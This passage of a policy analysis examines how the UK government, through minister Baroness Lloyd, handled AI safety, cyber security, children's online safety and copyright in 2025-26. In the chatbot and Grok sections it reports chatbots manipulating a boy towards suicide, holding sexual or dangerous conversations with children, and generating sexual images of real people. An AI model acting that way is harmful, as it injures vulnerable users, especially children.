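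In October 2026 Narayan said AISI had more than 100 technical specialists and was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that the government had been working with developers and the United States to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release, which suggests ministers thought AISI could lose that access.

### Tarassenko's bill and Harding's commission

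The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no statute of its own and relies on companies to let it test their models. Two weeks after joining the Lords, Lloyd answered a written question about giving AISI binding regulatory functions. Her answer, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), begins by describing AISI's commitment to "rigorous, scientific research".

In the January debate, Tarassenko wanted the government to consult on putting AISI in statute and legally requiring companies to open their models for testing. Lloyd said that close collaboration with developers had made the testing possible and that "we think this is the best way to proceed". This approach has some merit. Companies may share more with a scientific partner than with an inspector, and in June the minister said AISI had early access because developers respected it. But goodwill is least useful when a company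 has a strong commercial reason to launch a model.

On 4 June Tarassenko described a bill he had drafted to make AISI an independent statutory body. It would test advanced systems before and after release and advise both the government and Parliament. The bill had failed to win a place in the ballot for private members' bills. He worried most that a future government could repurpose AISI or close it overnight. He thought the matter urgent because Anthropic had put the chance of AI improving itself by 2028 at more than 50%.

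Lloyd replied that she "heartily" agreed with the praise for AISI and that the government would give it the funding it needed through the spending review (Hansard). She said nothing about the bill. Funding from one government does not protect AISI from the next, which was the danger Tarassenko had described. Seven weeks later, Burnham kept AISI but moved it to another department, which shows how easily a prime minister can rearrange a body that Parliament did not create.

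Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, raised the ethics of superintelligence on 26 January, asking for a commission like Warnock's to decide what rules should apply to it. She worried that AISI was working out what AI does "rather than what it should do". Lloyd replied that AISI studied the science and the implications of AI, worked with other research institutes and published its findings. Her reply did not address Harding's distinction, because society would still have to decide what to allow after AISI had measured what a model can do.

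Hunt and Tarassenko supported the idea three days later. Hunt recalled Harding's argument that the Warnock committee had settled public concerns and so given British embryology a competitive advantage. Harding asked again on 4 June, suggesting a commission followed by a green paper and a white paper, the usual steps towards a considered law. Lloyd did not mention the proposal in her reply.

The proposal has weaknesses that Lloyd might have pointed out. The Warnock committee began work in 1982 and the resulting act passed in 1990, and eight years would be very slow for AI. The act's rules also governed laboratories in Britain, whereas companies abroad build most frontier models. A commission could still have helped ministers decide what to ask for in international talks.

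### British AI capacity

Lloyd's claim that Britain would be safest if it led in AI depends on industrial policies. In January she listed the Sovereign AI Unit, which was investing over £500 million in British companies, and five AI growth zones, where the government speeds up the building of data centres, along with public computing power and digital skills training. A week earlier, Leong had told peers that the Sovereign AI Unit was meant to secure Britain's ability to "access, shape and, where necessary, control" critical AI capabilities (UK Parliament).

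All this affects safety indirectly. A data centre in a growth zone may run an American model, and hosting that model gives Britain little say over how the developer built it. The Sovereign AI Unit's budget was more than 30 times the Alignment Project's. This comparison leaves out the rest of AISI's budget but gives some idea of where the new money was going.

Tarassenko twice pressed the government to develop a British language model. On 17 November 2025 he noted that Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland had launched their own. Lloyd said that language models were within the Sovereign AI Unit's remit, but that the priority was "to secure UK access to the best models", partly through partnerships. Britain would fund areas where it had an advantage, such as narrower models for defence or drug discovery. This was a sensible use of a limited budget as long as Britain could still get models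 from foreign suppliers.

In June 2026 the United States showed that it could cut off the supply. Tarassenko, who advises the Alan Turing Institute, said on 16 June that the institute could lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars", using data from bodies such as the BBC and the Met Office. A model that cheap would be unlikely to match Mythos, but it might be a useful fallback for public services. The minister promised to raise the proposal with the department and write to him.

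Peers also asked what ministers meant by "sovereign" AI. The minister said it was about more than controlling models, and that Britain should build leverage by producing technologies "that no one else can live without". She put total investment at £1.6 billion: £500 million for British AI firms and £1.1 billion for an AI hardware plan, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chip.

A week later Markham asked Lloyd what talks the government had held to keep reliable access to important AI systems. She described the hardware plan and the investment fund, but mentioned no talks. Lord Brooke of Alverthorpe, a Labour peer, asked whether Britain would have its own independent AI. Lloyd said the government was supporting "non-language frontier models", such as those of the British company Ineffable Intelligence. If these investments succeed, other countries may be less willing to cut off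 Britain's access to AI. That will take years, and until then British users will depend on decisions made in Washington.

### Adoption, skills and jobs

Lloyd also argued that Britain had to use AI widely to benefit from it. On 15 December 2025 she took questions on the Technology Adoption Review, which examined how businesses take up new technology. One peer said the review had found a confusing number of support schemes, many of them short-lived and hard for small firms to navigate. Another welcomed its regional AI adoption hubs but asked whether the government was doing enough about AI literacy (Westminster Brief). By July 2026, ministers were talking about improving the skills of 10 million workers.

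The government said much less about the jobs AI might remove. In January, after avoiding St John's question, Lloyd told peers that a new AI and future of work unit would look at the effect on the workforce. On 16 July a peer asked what staff reductions the government expected from the £3 billion it was committing to its own use of AI. The minister, probably Lloyd, gave no figure and said a new AI Economics Institute would advise on the labour market. The government was already spending the money and should have been able to say something about its own staff, even if it is reasonable to study the question before making a forecast.

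### AI and cyber security

Cyber security is the part of AI policy closest to Lloyd's own job. In January 2026 she pointed to a code of practice for securing AI systems, which she hoped other countries would follow. On 16 June she told peers that many basic precautions would make models such as Mythos less effective as weapons. That advice is useful for businesses that have neglected their defences, but the same models can also find previously unknown flaws.

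Her main project was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which replaces rules from 2018. It extends regulation to data centres and firms that manage other organisations' IT, and sets deadlines for reporting incidents in services such as energy, water and health. Ministers could also issue directions to companies on national security grounds, according to The Record. Lloyd had argued that leaving particular technologies out of the bill would stop it going out of date.

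The government changed its mind about that in the autumn. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. Three days later, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers were calling for emergency powers, including an "AI kill switch". On 12 October the government said it would consider how organisations could report near misses involving AI, and a week later it tabled the AI amendment to Lloyd's bill.

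Lloyd played a small public part in the October announcement. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes her, as cyber minister, saying that the government was putting "cyber security and AI preparedness" at the heart of the country's digital future. She also mentioned pilots that used AI to protect public services. According to Narayan's statement the same day, these had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments. The warnings about autonomous AI in the release came from Narayan.

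Her record on cyber security has drawn criticism too. The Record reports that she was the minister in charge when the government weakened planned protections for telecoms networks after the companies complained about cost and practicality. She had promised a National Cyber Action Plan for the summer of 2026, but in mid-October Narayan was still calling it "upcoming". In November the Lords National Resilience Committee said that the government "appears complacent" and that regulators needed a wider remit and enough resources to enforce the rules. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that the committee thought the bill fell short of the security standards the country needed. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications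 challenges* (2026).

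## Chatbots, children and copyright

Peers also questioned Lloyd about harm that AI was already doing. Some chatbots were holding sexual or dangerous conversations with children, and developers had trained models on books, music and pictures without paying the people who made them. Britain had the Online Safety Act and copyright law to deal with these problems, but peers said that neither was working. In the spring of 2026 the government sought new powers over chatbots, but it decided to gather more evidence on copyright.

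### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act 2023 deals mainly with social media and search engines. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In a written answer of 25 November 2025, in UK Parliament's *Internet* (2025), Lloyd said the Act covers chatbots that let users share content with one another and chatbots that search live websites for their answers. Both kinds must meet the Act's duties on illegal and harmful content.

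The question was about conversations in which the chatbot does not search the web. Lloyd did not address these directly, but her answer implies that the Act does not cover a chatbot that talks privately to one user and relies only on its training. Many companion apps, which play the part of a friend or partner, can work this way. She added that the Technology Secretary had asked officials to find out what gaps there were, "if any".

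On 4 December Lloyd took regulations strengthening the Act through a Lords committee. They made cyberflashing (sending someone unwanted sexual images) and encouraging self-harm priority offences, so platforms must assess the risk of each and take specific steps to prevent it. She said that 7% of people aged 18 to 24 had come across content encouraging self-harm in a four-week period (Hansard, 2025). These duties would not apply to a chatbot outside the Act either. Lloyd said the review would make sure there was no gap in coverage.

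Six days later a peer asked Lloyd to look at chatbots that make harmful suggestions to children. She gave much the same answer, that the Act already covered many of them and that the Technology Secretary was checking for gaps. Most of that exchange, in Hansard's *Children* (2025), was about whether Britain should follow Australia and ban under-16s from social media. Lloyd said that "nothing is off the table" but that any action needed robust evidence. She also said the government did not see a causal relationship between social media use and children's development. Another peer cited a former US Surgeon General, who had linked more than three hours of social media a day to depression and anxiety. Lloyd accepted this was important evidence but did not change her position.

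### Grok and sexual deepfakes

In January 2026 people used Grok, the AI tool on the social media platform X, to make sexual images of real women and children. The Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes child abuse images, reported criminal pictures of children as young as 11. The Technology Secretary told MPs that a new offence of creating or requesting intimate images without consent would come into force that week, and that the government would ban "nudification" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs. Ofcom began investigating X. Lloyd answered for the government in the Lords on 14 January (Hansard, 2026).

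Peers welcomed the measures but complained about the delay. Parliament had created the offence in June 2025, after pressure from the Lords. Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative, said that she and survivors had been asking ministers to bring it into force ever since. Clement-Jones asked why it had taken a crisis for the government to act. Lloyd did not explain the delay. When she called the images shocking, Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher who campaigns for children's safety online, disagreed, saying that peers had expected this and that the government had resisted their amendments on the subject in recent weeks.

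Kidron wanted chatbot providers to assess risks and companies to be required by law to reduce the risks they found. Lloyd offered to discuss this with the minister in charge of the relevant bill. Clement-Jones asked for mandatory safety testing of high-risk models before release. Lloyd replied that testing for illegal material was voluntary, but that the government had ruled nothing out. The government was also creating a legal defence so that selected experts could test models for their ability to produce illegal images without committing an offence.

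Lloyd gave her most precise answer to Baroness Shawcross-Wolfson, a Conservative, who asked whether the ban on nudification apps would cover every app able to make these images. Lloyd said it would cover only tools designed for that purpose, not general-purpose AI. The ban would therefore not have covered Grok, the tool that had caused the scandal, though the new offence could still apply to Grok's users and X still had duties under the Online Safety Act. But Shawcross-Wolfson rightly warned that developers could add other functions to an app to escape the ban.

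### Kidron's offences and the government's power

In March 2026 the government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill to deal with the gap. The amendment would let the Secretary of State bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act by regulation. Lord Hanson of Flint led for the government instead of Lloyd because the bill belonged to the Home Office, where he was a minister.

Kidron objected that the "very broad power is not matched by substance", according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*. She said the amendment did not define a chatbot, dealt only with illegal content and did nothing about enforcement. Its wording covered any internet service that could generate content with AI, but officials had told her they intended to narrow this later and could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI or search. She described the death of Sewell Setzer,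 a boy whom a chatbot had manipulated and encouraged to kill himself. She said parents in such cases had nowhere to go for help, because Ofcom has no duty to handle individual complaints and the police see no human perpetrator.

She proposed a set of criminal offences instead. One would have applied to anyone who supplied a chatbot that produced content promoting terrorism, or who failed to assess that risk first, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The police could have enforced these offences at once. But under her wording, a developer who had tried hard to prevent such content might still commit an offence if the chatbot produced it. Kidron offered to work with the government to improve the wording. Hanson asked for "breathing space" to consult, and reminded peers that they could reject the regulations that followed.

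The Lords backed Kidron, but the Commons replaced her proposed offences with a power to amend the Online Safety Act and a duty to report on progress by December 2026. When the bill came back on 16 April, according to Hansard, Clement-Jones said that a report would "protect absolutely no one today". He also complained that the power left out chatbots that broke no law but were designed to make children emotionally dependent. Hanson replied that everyone shared the same aim and disagreed only about how best to achieve it.

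The bill had become an act by 9 June, apparently without Kidron's proposed offences. On 28 April she told peers that the government had whipped its members against "an offence to which the police could respond".

Kidron had also argued that adding chatbots to the Act would achieve little if Ofcom did not enforce it, and said the Act had so far produced a single fine of £55,000. This is hard to reconcile with Lloyd's statement in January that Ofcom had imposed four penalties, one of them over £1 million. Kidron's argument about complaints was stronger, because parents would still have nobody to call even if fines were larger.

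### Lloyd and the ban for under-16s

Lloyd was more directly involved in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill. Lord Nash, a Conservative former minister, had persuaded the Lords to require regulations within 12 months to keep under-16s off social media. On 25 March she opened and closed a debate, asking peers to drop this requirement and instead accept a power for ministers to restrict children's access to online services. The full exchange is in Hansard's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026).

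She argued that the government should finish its consultation first. It had already received over 30,000 responses, and Nash's amendment might commit ministers to measures that turned out not to be the best. Her strongest point was that the amendment covered only services on which users see one another's content, while the consultation also looked at chatbots and gaming.

Peers doubted that the government would use its power. One pointed out that its proposals did not oblige ministers to do anything, according to Westminster Brief. Lloyd assured the House that "it is not if we act but how". Nash replied that he saw "no real commitment" in the consultation or in ministers' public statements. Two months earlier, Lloyd had told peers that a ban was "not our current policy". The government lost the vote by 266 to 141.

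Lloyd held talks with peers over Easter, and one of them thanked her for this in the chamber (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Smith of Malvern, an education minister, led the final stage on 28 April and thanked peers on behalf of Lloyd and herself. Under the compromise, ministers now had to use the power, and had to make regulations within 12 months of a progress report, which was due after three months. They could extend the 12-month deadline once, by six months (Hansard, 2026). Clement-Jones complained that families might therefore wait 21 months in total.

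Baroness Fox made the opposite objection, asking why the government had committed itself to restrictions for under-16s before the consultation ended, when it had argued against Nash that it could not prejudge the result. Smith answered that the consultation had always been about which restrictions to introduce, not whether to act. This matched what Lloyd had said in March, but not her more open position in December and January.

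On 15 June the government announced a ban on social media for under-16s, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026). The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) attributes the decision to "overwhelming public demand", including the support of nine in ten parents. Although public support is a legitimate reason for a law, it is not the robust evidence of harm that Lloyd had asked for in December and said was missing.

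The government also became more willing to set deadlines for companies. On 9 June a minister, probably Lloyd, told peers that technology companies had three months to put nudity detection on children's phones and tablets or face legislation. Hansard's *Digital Safety* (2026) records a Conservative asking why, if the protection was so necessary, the government did not legislate at once. The minister said officials were already drafting a law in case the companies did not comply.

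Ministers laid the first regulations on the under-16 limit on 8 December, to take effect on 26 May 2027. Lloyd had promised in March that both Houses would vote on any such regulations. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026), the regulations apply to platforms that let users view other users' content and have features such as infinite feeds. A private chatbot does not fit that description, so the regulations have the same limitation that Lloyd had criticised in Nash's amendment.

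Mitchell (2026), in *UK to Ban Social Media for Under-16s Starting in 2027*, reported that the government's June announcement included a planned bar on romantic chatbots for under-18s. There is no sign yet of regulations that bring private chatbots as a whole under the Online Safety Act. Until ministers make such regulations, the duties that apply to a chatbot still depend largely on the distinctions Lloyd drew in November 2025.

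### Training AI on protected works

Baroness Keeley, the Labour chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, linked deepfakes to copyright during the exchange about Grok. She argued that a model could make sexual images only because its developer had trained it on masses of unfiltered material from the web, and asked whether this gave ministers a new reason to require developers to be open about their training data. Lloyd said these were good questions but responded by talking about testing finished models.

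To train a model, a developer copies an enormous number of works, and the model learns statistical patterns from them. Copyright gives authors, musicians and other rights holders control over copying, so a developer who copies their work in Britain needs a licence unless an exception applies. AI companies have asked for a text and data mining exception, which would let them copy protected works for training without a licence.

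In December 2024 the government consulted on four options:

- leave the law as it is;
- require a licence in every case;
- create a broad exception for data mining;
- create an exception but let rights holders opt out, and make developers more open about their data.

The government preferred the copyright exception with an opt-out. Most of the 11,520 responses rejected this, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Creators thought opting out would be impractical, and did not want AI to learn from their work without payment and then compete with them. Some AI developers and researchers also disliked the option, because it would be stricter than the law in rival countries.

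The dispute spread to the bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Kidron tabled amendments to make developers disclose what they had used. In May 2025 the minister agreed that transparency was important but said the bill was not "the right vehicle" for it, as Hansard records. The two Houses sent the bill back and forth until they reached a compromise. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026) explains that the government agreed to publish an economic assessment and a report by 18 March 2026. The government also promised talks with parliamentarians.

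Those talks were due to begin on 18 November 2025. The day before, Clement-Jones, who chairs a society that collects payments for authors, told Lloyd that the talks would be meaningless if no bill followed. She replied that it would be "premature to decide the nature or timing of legislation" until they had finished. Lord Brennan of Canton, a Labour peer, asked her to accept at least the principle that developers need creators' active consent. Lloyd called this an important point and said the talks would let rights holders present their views, but she did not accept the principle (Hansard). Her caution was reasonable at that stage, because announcing a decision before the talks would have made them pointless. In written answers on 3 February and 17 March 2026, she referred peers to the coming report.

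### The case for licensing and the case for waiting

Keeley's committee, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, published its own conclusions first, in *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) on 6 March. It had heard 21 witnesses, according to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* (2026). SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026) says the committee attributed the problem to widespread unlicensed use and developers' secrecy about it, not to outdated copyright law.

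The committee wanted ministers to rule out a copyright exception with an opt-out and to adopt a "licensing-first" approach. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026) adds that the committee called for more detailed disclosure than the EU's high-level summaries. A novelist who cannot find out whether a company has copied her books has little chance of suing it or negotiating a fee. Detailed disclosure would solve that problem and might also help honest developers show that they had paid. Broadcast reported that the committee thought weakening the creative industries to help AI companies would be a "very poor bet".

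Twelve days later the government dropped its preference for the opt-out but did not choose another option. Lloyd announced this in the Lords by repeating the Technology Secretary's written statement, *Copyright and AI Progress* (UK Parliament, 2026). The government rejected "any suggestion that we must choose" between the creative industries, which it valued at £146 billion a year, and the AI sector.

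Its report gave several reasons for waiting. Ministers had little evidence of how copyright affects AI development in Britain, and nobody could be sure that a looser law would attract much investment. Courts abroad, especially in the United States, were still deciding whether training on protected works was lawful. The EU was reviewing its new transparency rules, and the market for licences was growing without any new law.

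These are good reasons not to rush into an exception, which would be hard to reverse once companies had trained models under it. They also show a difficulty with compulsory licensing, since developers can train their models in a country with looser rules, where British copyright law has little reach. But the argument for delaying a disclosure requirement is weaker. Parliament could impose one on any company that offers a model in Britain, wherever the training took place. The government already agreed that greater transparency helps rights holders, but it worried that a strict duty might have "disproportionate effects on AI development or deployment".

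On 26 March Viscount Colville of Culross, a crossbench member of Keeley's committee, raised the subject during a question on the AI Growth Lab. He accused the government of planning to "sit on their hands" while other countries tried out transparency rules, and asked why Britain was not leading. In Hansard's *AI Growth Lab* (2026), Lloyd listed work on digital replicas (AI copies of a person's face or voice), labels for AI content and ways for creators to control their work online. She then said, "we have not as yet found a solution that will address all the concerns".

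That was a frank answer, but no law could meet the standard it set. Any decision will disappoint somebody, because creators want payment for work that many developers want to use for free.

Lloyd gave four written answers on copyright on 28 April. One peer asked whether the government would make disclosure compulsory, by what procedure and when. She described plans to develop best practice with industry but answered none of the three points (UK Parliament). Another asked whether existing copyright law could work without compulsory disclosure. Lloyd replied that greater transparency "can help right holders enforce their rights", which comes close to conceding that enforcement is harder without it, but she again offered only best practice (UK Parliament). When asked about cheap ways for very small creative businesses to defend their rights, she said the government would consider enforcement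 in further work (UK Parliament).

That work soon fell behind schedule. The March statement had promised a summer consultation on digital replicas, an autumn interim report on labelling, a review of creators' control over their work and a working group on small creative organisations. On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, wrote to the minister for creative industries to ask what had happened to them. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), shows that the consultation had still not begun. She also asked which minister was responsible for AI and copyright, which the July reorganisation had left unclear.

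In its 27 August reply to Phelan's petition for compulsory disclosure, *Protect creators' rights*, the government was still offering best practice. Courts may settle part of the dispute before ministers do. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* describes how Getty Images, a picture library, took its claim against the AI company Stability AI to the Court of Appeal in late 2026 after losing in the High Court. The judgment will leave other copyright questions open.

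### Why ministers acted sooner on chatbots

Defeats in the Lords pushed the government to act on children's safety, but they only partly explain why it moved faster there than on copyright. Peers had fought just as hard over copyright in 2025 and won only a report. The scandal over Grok and the campaign by bereaved parents made it much harder for ministers to treat the harm from AI and social media as a question for further research. There was also little disagreement about the aim. Hanson told peers that the whole House wanted to stop illegal chatbots, whereas on copyright the government was trying to please two industries with opposing interests.

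Ministers say they need better evidence before any change to copyright law, and need to see what foreign courts decide and how transparency rules and the licensing market develop. They also fear losing access to AI. Their March report says that any new enforcement measures must be proportionate so that Britain can still get the latest technology.

The government asked Parliament for a power over chatbots before it had settled the definition of a chatbot or most of the detail. It could do the same for training data by taking a power to require disclosure and then consulting on how much developers must reveal. Creators might reasonably make Kidron's objection to such a power, because they still could not find out which companies had copied their work until ministers used the power.
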